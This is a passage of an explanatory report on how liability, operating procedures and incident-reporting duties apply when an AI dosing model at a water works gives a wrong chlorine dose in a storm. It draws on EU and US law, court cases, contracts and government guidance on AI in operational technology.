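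If the supplier issues a safety update in March and the water company has still not installed it when the storm comes in May, the supplier may not be liable for the missing update. The question is then whether the company's delay was reasonable. This limit on the update rule matters in operational technology because owners are slow to install updates.

Most residents could find it too hard to prove a defect in an opaque model, so the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the court may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could mean compiling new material rather than handing over a million lines of log data.

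A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Under the second of these, a supplier's breach of its high-risk duties under the AI Act could also help residents prove their case. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

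Manufacturers can still escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may depart from this "development risk" defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will largely keep it. If a model fails in a way that no test could have revealed, a Finnish supplier may have to pay while a German one does not. Finland has in effect decided that the injured person should be compensated even if there is a responsibility gap.

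A directive takes effect through national law, and most states were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Where a state misses the deadline, a resident generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private supplier, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

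The directive does not cover claims that the water company used a sound product carelessly. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims about careless use therefore still depend on 27 national legal systems, and the claimant often has to prove what went wrong inside the company.

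### Negligence and shared fault in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to either EU law. An injured person usually sues under state law, for negligence, product liability or both.

Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality. A precaution is due when its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

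*B* < *P* · *L*

Suppose testing the dosing model on old storm records would cost $50,000 and would reveal the problem. If there is a 5% chance that a severe storm will otherwise cause $10 million of harm while the model is in service, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000. That is ten times the cost of the test, so a company that skipped it would look negligent. Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody knows the probability so precisely, but it shows why "we could not have predicted that dose" is a poor defence when a cheap test would have exposed the risk.

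Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade can lag behind in adopting a useful device. By the same reasoning, a water company could be negligent for trusting a model too early or, some years from now, for refusing one that would have predicted a storm, even if other companies did the same.

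Under product liability, a claimant can argue instead that the supplier designed the product badly or failed to warn of its dangers. In many states, a claimant who alleges bad design must show that there was a reasonable alternative design, such as a dosing model that sounds an alarm when river conditions differ from its training data. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, and a claim is easier when the software is part of a machine.

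*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide the blame between a machine's maker and the person supervising it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. When McGee dropped his phone and looked for it, the car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

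Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

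The jury found both McGee and Tesla at fault, McGee for being distracted and Tesla for its design. That matters to a control-room supplier whose only safeguard is an attentive operator. But juries don't explain how they divide fault, and one Florida verdict about a car is a weak guide to how another jury would decide a case about a water works. Under the EU's directive, by contrast, a manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person full compensation even if someone else was also at fault, and has to pursue that other person for a share.

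### The person at the console

The operator on shift is the least likely of the three to pay compensation. The AI Act's duties fall on the deployer, which is the company, not its employee. In Europe and the United States, an employer is generally liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, and it has the money and insurance to pay claims.

Criminal law can still reach individuals, especially those who conceal a danger. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well at Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. For years, the utility's staff had used too little chlorine and recorded false residual readings. The case involved no AI or sophisticated automation. The manager, Stan Koebel, and his brother Frank, the foreman, pleaded guilty to common nuisance, and Stan went to jail. An operator who falsifies nothing and accepts a plausible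 dose from a model the company told them to use is in a very different position.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car generally commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or otherwise breaks the law through the way it drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. If the car prompts them to take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they are responsible for the driving again.

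The company that obtained the authorisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes answerable for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not receive a driver's conviction or penalty points. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information can be a crime, for which senior managers may be personally liable. Injured people claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

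The Act addresses the moral crumple zone directly, because a person who was not driving cannot be blamed for how the car was driven. Control-room operators have no such protection. A similar rule for the 60-second reactor would protect the operator from blame for any response that began before they had time to diagnose the fault. This rule would be harder to write because each plant has its own faults and time limits, whereas cars on public roads share one set of traffic laws.

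### How contracts move the loss

The parties can also agree in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, for example if residents sue the water company over a defect in the model. A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees.

Suppose the water company pays €200,000 a year for the dosing model, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. Residents win €10 million from the company. Even if the model caused all the harm, the company recovers €200,000 from the supplier and bears the other €9.8 million.

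The cap does not bind the residents, because they never signed the contract. EU law forbids a manufacturer to limit its product liability towards injured people, so the residents could claim the full €10 million from the supplier instead. But if the contract also obliges the water company to indemnify the supplier for claims about the model's use, the supplier may recover the money from the company. An owner that negotiates the cap but overlooks the indemnity can end up bearing almost the whole loss, whichever party the residents sue.

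An indemnity is also worth only what the other side can pay. A start-up with €1 million in the bank may promise to cover any loss, but it would be insolvent long before it had covered this loss, so insurance matters more than generous wording. The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to recover its losses from that company.

Good contracts also secure information. The European Union requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to specify in writing what information, access and help they will give. The water company needs similar terms with its supplier, because a court may order it to explain a dose that only the supplier can reconstruct. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim and state who is responsible for safety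 updates. The contract for the dosing model should at least have required the supplier to disclose what the training data left out, so that the company would have known it included no storms.

### The storm under EU law

Suppose a supplier first sells the dosing model in 2028, to a water company that its government has designated as a critical entity. The storm comes a year later, the operator accepts a dose that is too low, and people fall ill. The country has put the new directive into law.

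The authority that enforces the AI Act would probably start with the supplier. It would ask whether the training data suited a river that floods, whether the instructions disclosed that storms were missing from the data, and whether the operator could tell when conditions were outside what the model had been trained on. It would then ask whether the company followed the instructions and gave the night operator enough training and time. The supplier and the company could both be fined. The drinking-water regulator could also act against the company over the low residual, regardless of how the company chose the dose.

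Residents would have a good claim against the supplier. They could point to the low residual and the infections, and ask the court to order disclosure of the training and test records. If the supplier refused, the court would presume a defect. The development-risk defence should fail, because running the model on ten years of river records would have revealed the problem. The supplier's best defence is a clear instruction not to use the model in storms. The company's failure to follow that instruction, rather than the defect, might then be the cause of the harm, but a court could answer that storms at a water works are foreseeable and that the supplier should have built in an alarm instead of relying on the manual.

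They could also sue the water company for negligence under national law. Drinking water is arguably a product too, in which case the company might be liable as its manufacturer without proof of carelessness.

If the company had instead put the same model into service in November 2026, the new directive would not apply to it, and it is doubtful whether the 1985 rules cover stand-alone software. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply either, unless the model's design had since changed significantly or the 2030 deadline for public authorities had passed. The residents would depend mainly on their claims against the water company.

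### The storm under US law

In an American state, residents would probably sue the company for negligence and the supplier for a defective design and a failure to warn. The company could be negligent for not testing the model on storms, and the supplier for not disclosing that the model's data included none. The company would normally be legally responsible for the operator's conduct.

Suppose the jury sets damages at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the company and 40% to the supplier. State law then determines how much the residents receive. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its share, while under joint and several liability the residents can collect the whole sum from either defendant. Many American water systems belong to local governments, and state law may bar claims against them or cap the damages they owe. Two of the table's three cases use a cap of $1 million.

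| Rule | Supplier pays | Water company pays | Residents receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, no limit | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Several liability, company's payment limited | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability, company's payment limited | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |

The jury reaches the same verdict in all three cases, but the supplier pays more than twice as much in the third as in the second. A supplier that sells to public waterworks in a state with joint and several liability therefore has a strong reason to find out how its customers staff the night shift.

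## How do operating procedures change when an AI component is added?

After the storm, a regulator or a court would ask to see the water company's operating procedures. If they still describe a laboratory test and a printed table of doses, although operators have been accepting a model's figures for a year, then the night operator had no written instructions on when to distrust the model or what to do instead. The company would struggle to show that it had considered either question.

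### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice for asset owners is still the voluntary guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency's AI centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. The guidance does not change existing legal duties, but a court could consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

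The agencies set out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Owners should train staff to interpret a model's output, check it against other evidence and keep the skills to run the plant without it.
2. **Consider whether AI suits the task.** An established method may be enough. In the agencies' fictional example, a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime.
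3. **Establish governance.** Managers, engineers and security staff should agree who does what, and test the system away from the live plant first.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should monitor the AI component and make sure the process can continue when it fails.

Under the fourth principle, the agencies also make humans responsible for functional safety, which is safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. They regard AI as another tool that people make for this purpose, so each company's procedures must name a person, not the model, as responsible for each safety step.

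The agencies do not seem to have revised their advice that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The document's history lists only the original version, and CISA's web edition still had the same wording in mid-2026. Under this advice, an operator could ask a language model to find a page in the pump manual, but should not ask it to decide whether the pump is safe to restart.

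*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, May 2026), the six-agency guidance that warned of excessive privileges, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The six agencies wrote it for office IT and refer readers to the December document for OT, so it supplements that earlier advice.

Under the December guidance, owners should write clear procedures for normal operation, interventions and incidents, but the guidance contains no sample procedure, so for now companies have to work out most of the steps themselves. NIST may provide more detail in a planned profile for AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile will cover fail-safe operation and systems that degrade gracefully. NIST also proposed adding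 AI to its guide to OT security, but the September announcement of the new draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), does not list AI among the main updates.

### Treating a new model version as an engineering change

Plants that handle dangerous materials already have a routine called management of change. US rules on highly hazardous chemicals, for example, require a company to review a change to equipment or procedures before making it, and to train the people it affects. Replacing a part with an equivalent one needs no such review.

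A retrained model may recommend a different dose for the same river water, so it needs review even though it can look like an equivalent part because its name and screen are the same.

CISA and its partners suggest passing an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change process, and separately advise owners to update and validate models regularly. Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, lists suppliers' updates among the reasons a model may start to behave differently in service. The natural way to combine this advice is to review every new version as an engineering change, though CISA and its partners stop short of recommending that.

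The reviewer should ask what aims the model was given as well as what data it learned from. Monsia and colleagues required their chlorine controllers to balance five aims: low infection risk, few breaches of the chlorine limits, low chlorine use, even concentrations across the network, and steady doses. Giving more weight to saving chlorine is a decision about public health, even if a developer records it as tuning.

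The reviewer also needs a test that the new version can fail. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system in which a retrained model must beat the current one on overall measures and also meet fixed standards. The fixed standards matter because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. For example, a new dosing model could outperform the current one over a year of records but do dangerously worse on the ten storm days in that year.

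| Version | Average error, 355 ordinary days | Average error, 10 storm days | Average error, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.10 mg/L | 0.30 mg/L | 0.105 mg/L |
| Retrained | 0.08 mg/L | 0.60 mg/L | 0.094 mg/L |

The retrained model performs better over the whole year, but its errors during storms are twice as large. A fixed limit of 0.40 mg/L on storm days would keep it out of service.

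Some models change too often for a committee to review each version. *Operational machine learning for park-scale irrigation to support urban cooling* (2025) describes a system that refreshes its models every day at 16:00, before it plans the night's watering. A company could approve such a routine once, specifying the data it may use, the tests each version must pass and the largest change it may make. A version that failed a test would not be used, and any change outside those terms would need a full review.

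Products that learn continuously are harder to fit into this scheme. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore's software starts with a "warm-up phase" on historical data. That data includes operators' past choices, so the software may learn their bad habits as well as their good ones. The company would need to save copies of the model at fixed intervals and decide how far the model may move from the approved version before an engineer reviews it. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend keeping versions of an agent so that staff can return to one that behaved well.

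### Who owns the model?

The manager who signs off on a model when it enters service can also be its model owner, accountable for it afterwards. The December guidance calls for clear roles but does not mention a model owner. ASD's ACSC and its partners come closer to describing one, telling organisations to define who owns the risk of an AI agent and who is accountable for its errors.

At the water works, the water-quality manager is a better choice for model owner than the head of the data team. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, warns of models that data scientists approve but the engineers who run the process never review. The model owner also needs the power to switch the model off. Thermos calls for someone to have authority to suspend an AI function when its output looks unsafe or uncertain. At night, the operator has to have that authority too.

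### Thresholds for going back to non-AI control

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, but they give no figures. For the dosing model, a company might start with something like this:

| What staff or equipment check | Illustrative threshold | Problem it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Organic matter in the river | Above the highest value in the training data | A storm |
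| Two chlorine analysers | More than 0.2 mg/L apart for 10 minutes | A faulty sensor |
| Recommended dose | Outside the approved range | A gross error |
| Time since the last recommendation | More than 15 minutes | A crash or lost connection |
| Forecast residual against measured residual | Average error above 0.15 mg/L for a week | Drift |

Only the threshold for organic matter would have helped in the storm. The recommended dose was plausible, the model was running and the analysers were working. Forecast errors would have revealed the problem too late, because people were already drinking the water by the time the residual fell at the far end of the network.

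In the factory system, a conventional controller always runs in parallel with the learned controller. It takes over if the learned controller is unavailable, produces a set point outside its range, or is overruled by an operator. These triggers are sensible, but at the water works the takeover would have depended entirely on the night operator overruling the learned controller.

The fallback also needs maintenance. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) tests a pump controller with a fallback that imitates conventional operators. The fallback ignores changes in the electricity price and keeps the storage tank at least 68% full in the early morning. It has perfect knowledge of future demand, to represent the operators' experience, so it probably does better in the simulation than it would in practice. A printed dose table that nobody has revised since the model was installed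 would instead rely on outdated information.

Going back to the model should be harder than leaving it. With a single limit, river readings that hover around it could switch the model on and off all night, and the dose would jump each time. The procedure can require several hours of readings well below the limit, followed by an engineer's approval.

### Alarms and independent checks

A fault-detection model can give operators mostly false alarms even if it is usually right. Suppose it checks the water every five minutes, or 8,640 times in 30 days. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, the operator gets about 86 false alarms. If one real fault occurs in that time and the model catches it, only about one alarm in 87 is real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about nine false alarms, so roughly one alarm in ten is real.

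CISA and its partners tell owners to compare how often false alarms occur with how often real faults do. In their generator example, false alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on it. Engineers could require a warning to persist for three checks before the alarm sounds, but that would delay a real alarm by ten minutes.

Ranking alarms by priority also helps. A new model's alarms could start at a low priority and move up once most of them prove real. A low reading from the chlorine analyser should stay at the top priority. A warning that river conditions are outside the range of the training data should also stay there, because it relies on a simple comparison with a known limit.

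The agencies suggest checking a model's output against other sensors or the operator's own senses. The operator at the water works can also check the dose by weighing the chlorine. If the works treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour at 1.8 milligrams per litre, it should use 1.8 kilograms of chlorine an hour, or 14.4 kilograms in an eight-hour shift. If the scales under the tank show that it used only 9.6 kilograms, the average dose was 1.2 milligrams per litre, even if the screen showed 1.8.

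The irrigation system has a "virtual sensor" that estimates a failed device's readings using data from a related source. This kept the watering schedule running during outages, but because the estimates come from other sensors, operators cannot use them as an independent check on those sensors. The screen should mark these values as estimates.

### Logs and shift handovers

The agencies want owners to keep timestamped logs of an AI component's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, if a model changes the dose through the night operator's account, the log will show that the operator made the change.

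For the dosing model, a useful record would include:

- the readings as the model received them, with any estimates marked
- the model version and its recommendation
- what the operator saw, chose and gave as a reason
- the dose that the pump delivered

Storage is not an obstacle to logging, since even one record a minute comes to 525,600 a year, or about half a gigabyte at a kilobyte each. Reviewing the logs of AI agents is a bigger problem. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive records in which people struggle to find anything useful. They also advise denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log.

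Operators still need to talk at the end of a shift, even when there is a log. If the outgoing operator has refused two recommendations because an analyser has read high since its last cleaning, an incoming operator who does not know this may well accept the third. The handover should cover whether the model is in use, which version is running, which sensors are doubtful and which recommendations the last shift refused. The December guidance does not mention shift handovers, although some plants receive their recommendations then. Wastewater Digest reports that software can send recommendations to operators' phones or tablets at shift changes.

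### The chlorine dose, before and after

Before the model arrived, the water works might have had a procedure like this one:

| Step | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the river water | Laboratory technician | Laboratory manager | Nobody | Operator |
| 2. Look up the dose and set it | Operator | Shift supervisor | Technician, if the result is unusual | Nobody |
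| 3. Check the residual and correct the dose | Operator | Shift supervisor | Technician | Process engineer, if the residual nears a limit |
| 4. Record the dose and hand over | Operator | Shift supervisor | Nobody | Incoming operator |
| 5. Revise the dose table | Process engineer | Water-quality manager | Laboratory, operators | All shifts |

With a model that recommends a dose, and with the water-quality manager as model owner, it could become:

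| Step | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test and approve each model version, its dose range and its thresholds | Process engineer | Water-quality manager | Supplier, operators, laboratory | All shifts |
| 2. Hand over the model's state | Outgoing and incoming operators | Shift supervisor | Nobody | Process engineer, if the model is off |
| 3. Test the river water and compare the analysers | Technician and operator | Shift supervisor | Laboratory manager, if they disagree | Incoming operator |
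| 4. Look up a dose in the table, then open the recommendation | Operator | Shift supervisor | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5. Accept the recommendation if the two figures are close | Operator | Water-quality manager | Nobody | Nobody |
| 6. Refuse it if it looks wrong, and set the fallback dose | Operator | Shift supervisor | Process engineer on call | Water-quality manager |
| 7. Check the residual and correct the dose | Operator | Shift supervisor | Technician | Process engineer, if the residual nears a limit |
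| 8. Switch the model off at a threshold | Automatic switch, or the operator if it fails | Water-quality manager | Process engineer | Shift supervisor, supplier |
| 9. Maintain the log | Control engineer | Water-quality manager | Supplier | Operators |
| 10. Review refusals and errors every week | Process engineer | Water-quality manager | Operators, supplier | All shifts |
| 11. Keep the dose table up to date | Process engineer | Water-quality manager | Laboratory, operators | All shifts |

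The most important entry is in step 5. If the operator compared the figures and found them close, but the dose was still wrong, the water-quality manager has to explain why the company trusted the model. The operator answers to the supervisor for making the comparison, but not for failing to see what the model missed.

Suppose that at two in the morning the table gives 2.4 milligrams per litre and the model recommends 1.8, when the procedure allows a difference of 0.3. The operator then does the following:

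1. Refuse the recommendation and set 2.4, without waiting for permission. Keeping the previous dose may feel safer, but that dose suited yesterday's river.
2. Take a sample by hand and look at the river readings, to see whether the model has bad data or is outside its training.
3. Call the process engineer and tell the shift supervisor. If the engineer does not answer, stay with the table.
4. Write down the reason in a sentence, such as "organic matter higher than any day last year".
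5. Leave the model off until the engineer approves its return.

This works only if the table covers storms. If it covers only ordinary river conditions, the engineers need to have added a storm dose beforehand, with an upper limit that the operator must not exceed.

### What plants report

No survey seems to show how many plants have rewritten their procedures for AI. The published evidence mostly comes from suppliers and the trade press, which tend to report successes.

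Jacobs' *15 Use Cases* (2025) describes a model at the Agua Nueva plant in Pima County, Arizona, where operators had kept the chlorine residual higher than necessary to be sure of killing bacteria. Jacobs reports that the model cut disinfection chemical costs by 49%, with full regulatory compliance and "100% operator acceptance of recommendations". Wastewater Digest, apparently describing the same plant, reports a 49% fall in the chemical feed rate instead.

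The acceptance figure offers limited reassurance. It could mean that operators accepted every recommendation, or only that all of them were willing to use the tool. If they accepted every recommendation, they caught no errors, either because there were none or because they missed them. Wastewater Digest says such systems track both adoption and outcomes, and a company needs the outcome data to interpret the adoption figures.

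Rockwell Automation reports that EMWD, a Californian water agency, has fully automated its control of the air supplied to wastewater, which previously needed people to take over regularly. The agency expects to save $42,000 a year in electricity, and another $60,000 from a lower oxygen set point.

Other advisers, such as Zito and Wagner (2026), recommend against handing process control to software. Their training session for wastewater operators, *From Hype to Help*, describes AI as "a second screen you can ignore". This approach would need far fewer new procedures, provided operators feel free to ignore the AI.

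### Do the extra steps become paperwork?

The new chlorine procedure has eleven steps, up from five. An operator dealing with a failed pump and a ringing telephone may tick the boxes without making the comparison. Supervision would then be as poor as before, although the company would have better records of it. ISACA similarly argues that human approval should be a real power to override, and that operators should have the training and authority to use it.

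The steps also cost money. If they take an engineer an hour a day at $80 an hour, they would cost $29,200 a year, more than two thirds of EMWD's $42,000 saving. A small works might reasonably decide to keep its dose table. Zito and Wagner tell operators that a tool that saves neither time nor money does not belong at their plant. That calculation should include the time spent supervising the tool.

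Not every model needs all eleven steps. Thermos would allow periodic review for advice with minor consequences, and require stronger evidence and clearer ways to intervene where safety is at stake. A model that predicts when a pump needs grease might need only an owner, a log and a monthly review. The steps are written for a model that makes only one or two recommendations a shift. A model that updates every few minutes, as K-water's do, needs an approved range and automatic thresholds instead.

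The company can tell whether the steps work by looking at what they change. If the weekly review never leads anyone to adjust a threshold, retrain the model or correct the table, the company should fix the review or drop it.

CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for AI outputs to come with a clear account of how the system reached them, but leave open whether explanation tools are good enough for OT. Developers designed these tools mainly to help themselves understand a model, not to help an operator decide on a dose at night, so this step may deserve less trust than the others.

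Zito and Wagner tell operators that they can inspect one of these models and see how it reaches its results. That is true of some simple statistical models, and a company could choose one of those even if it is slightly less accurate. With a more opaque model, an explanation can still help the operator decide what to check. If the screen attributes a low dose to low organic matter while the river is brown, the operator knows which sensor to check. But an operator should never accept a dose that disagrees with the table and the hand sample just because the explanation is convincing.

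## Who must be told, and how quickly?

When the operator refuses a dose, the written procedure requires them to call the process engineer and tell the shift supervisor. That is enough if the bad dose never reached the water. If it has already entered the pipes, the supplier, the local hospital, the health authority, several regulators and anyone about to use the water also need to know. They will usually learn of the problem only after the control room does.

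### What the operator sees

A degraded model still works, but with poor data or growing errors. An out-of-range model runs normally, but in conditions its training did not cover. A silent model has stopped producing figures. A badly designed screen shows all three the same way, with "1.8 mg/L" in the usual place.

The easiest failure to miss is when a system stops updating, because a frozen figure looks like a steady one. In 2003, operators at an Ohio utility kept working without knowing that their alarm software, which was not AI, had stopped. A model that has crashed can't report its own crash, so something outside it has to check that it is still running. For example, if a new figure is due every five minutes, the display could cross out the old one after fifteen. Even showing the age of each figure beside it helps.

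When an input is outside the model's training range, a message such as "Organic matter 9 mg/L, highest in training 6" at least shows the operator which reading to check, whereas "low confidence" gives very little information. When a model has degraded, the screen can show how far off its recent forecasts were. The operator also needs to know what is controlling the pump now. "AI off" might mean that the pump is holding the last dose, following the table or stopped, and the operator needs to respond differently in each case.

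CISA and its partners would ideally put this monitoring on the screens operators already use. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. Slight drift in a model could therefore prompt only a changed label beside its figure and a line in the handover notes, while a model out of its range during a storm should trigger an alarm.

### Repeating instructions back

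The engineer who answers the telephone may tell the operator to set the dose to 2.4. On a bad line that can sound like 1.4. North American grid operators guard against this with three-part communication, which NERC requires for spoken, person-to-person instructions that change the state of the high-voltage grid:

1. The person giving the instruction states it.
2. The person receiving it repeats it, though not necessarily word for word.
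3. The first person confirms the repetition, or gives the instruction again if it was wrong.

If no answer comes, the sender has to try something else rather than assume the message arrived. Repeating the message back works because the sender hears what the receiver understood. A reply of "Yes, got it" would not reveal a mistake. A water works can adopt the same habit for doses and valve positions with almost no extra effort. But it catches only errors in passing on the message, so if the engineer chose the wrong dose, the operator will repeat that dose correctly and the error will go unnoticed.

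NERC's standard covers commands but not discussions of possible options. A recommendation on a screen is closer to a discussion, and a set point that a model sends straight to a controller is not spoken. In a machine version of repeating a command back, the controller would return the value it accepted and then compare that value with what the pump delivered. If the model sends 2.4, the controller returns 2.4 and the flow works out at 1.4, then the controller received the right value and the fault is in the pump or the meter.

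When one instruction is sent to many people at once, NERC requires the sender to verify only that at least one of them received it. A company that warns a hospital and two neighbouring utilities in a single e-mail should confirm that each of them received it, since confirmation from one doesn't show that the other two have been warned.

### What suppliers and asset owners should tell each other

Software suppliers already notify customers about security flaws. CISA and its partners want AI suppliers to also disclose any indication that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would include a dosing model's errors during storms, even if the model has no security flaws.

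The supplier is often the only party able to notice a rare fault. Suppose the model fails on one storm day in 1,000, and each works has ten storm days a year. A single works can expect one failure in a century, and its staff may well blame a dirty sensor. A supplier with 100 such customers can expect one failure a year. It could warn the other 99, but only if the first works reports the failure, even when an operator refused the dose and no harm followed.

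Operators and suppliers both have reasons to keep quiet. An operator's data can reveal how its plant runs, and reporting a near miss can look like admitting carelessness. A supplier that warns customers about a fault also gives them evidence they could use in a claim against it.

A contract can overcome some of this. It can name a contact on each side who answers at night, set a deadline for notice (such as 24 hours after a credible sign of trouble), and require each notice to state the versions affected, the conditions in which the fault appears, and what to do until there is a fix. The agencies also advise owners to specify when AI features can be switched off and to keep control of the switch. If only the supplier can disable the model, an owner warned on a Friday night may have to wait until the supplier's office opens on Monday.

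The European Union's AI Act will make part of this exchange compulsory in December 2027, when its high-risk rules for infrastructure apply. A provider that has to correct a non-compliant system must also inform deployers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

The Walkerton outbreak of 2000, which involved no AI, shows what can happen when notice is voluntary. The private laboratory that found bacteria in the town's water reported the result only to the utility. Under Ontario's guidelines, laboratories were also supposed to warn the authorities, but the guidelines were not legally binding. The utility's manager withheld the result from health officials and assured them that the water was fine. The public inquiry concluded that if he had told them when they first asked, they would have warned residents two days earlier and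 probably prevented 300 to 400 of the roughly 2,300 illnesses. A supplier that tells only its customer about a dangerous model similarly leaves the public relying on that customer to pass on the warning.

### Neighbours, emergency services and the public

The December 2025 guidance advises owners to list their AI components and any other components that rely on them. An owner can extend that list to outside organisations. For the water works, these would include a neighbouring company that buys treated water, a hospital with patients who have weak immune systems, a food factory and the health authority. Somebody should collect their night-time phone numbers before they are needed and ring them occasionally to check that they work.

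The company also needs a phone line that emergency services can reach. When robotaxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco, a call to the company that ran them was on hold for 53 minutes.

These people need different messages. The neighbouring company needs the dose, the time and the name of the affected main. The hospital needs to know whether to switch to bottled water. Residents need to know which streets are affected, that they should boil their water, and when to expect more news. None of them needs to know that night that a learned model chose the dose, so the company should not delay its warnings to establish this. It must explain the model's role later to the regulator and to the people who fell ill.

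Drinking-water law often sets its deadlines by what happened to the water, so the same deadline applies whether the cause was a bad model, a broken pump or an operator who fell asleep. A US water system that draws on a river or lake must tell its state by the end of the next business day if chlorine in the water entering its network falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. It must also warn customers within 24 hours of learning of the most acute dangers, such as an outbreak of waterborne disease.

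### Which legal clocks start without an attacker?

Laws on AI, cyber security and grid reliability add more deadlines. Several of these laws mainly address attacks, so the last column of the table shows how each law is likely to apply when an AI component malfunctions without being attacked.

| Rule | Trigger | Sender | Recipient | Deadline | Malfunction with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
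| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as serious harm to health | Provider | National authority enforcing the Act | As soon as a link to the system is reasonably likely; at most 15 days after learning of the incident | Starts |
| Same, after a death | Death that the system may have caused | Provider | Same | At most 10 days | Starts |
| Same, critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Provider | Same | At most 2 days | Starts |
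| EU NIS2 directive | Significant incident affecting data, or services that depend on network and information systems | Asset owner | National incident-response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | Starts for a crash; arguable for a wrong output |
| US CIRCIA rule (not yet in force) | Qualifying cyber incident | Asset owner | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred | Probably does not start |
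| Same, ransom | Ransom payment | Asset owner | CISA | 24 hours after paying | Does not start |
| NERC event reporting | Listed grid events, such as 30 minutes without any monitoring or control at a control centre | Grid company | NERC and others named in the company's plan | 24 hours, or the end of the next business day if later | Starts if the event reaches the threshold |
| NERC cyber incident reporting | Cyber attack that compromises or disrupts important grid systems | Grid company | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | One hour after identifying it as reportable | Does not start |

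The AI Act explicitly covers malfunctions, but Article 73 will affect infrastructure only once the high-risk rules apply. The two-day deadline may rarely apply. If a water works loses control of its chlorine overnight and recovers by morning, the disruption is serious but hardly irreversible, so the longer deadlines would apply if people fell ill. Article 73 requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so a water company that built its own model might send its main report to a different authority.

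NIS2, the EU's 2022 cyber security directive, also covers incidents that no attacker caused. The early warning must state whether the sender suspects a malicious cause, which would be pointless if every reportable incident had one. It is less clear whether a model that runs normally but recommends a bad dose has "compromised" any data or service. A water company unsure whether NIS2 applies could still face a similar 24-hour limit under the directive on critical entities, which covers significant disruptions of essential services.

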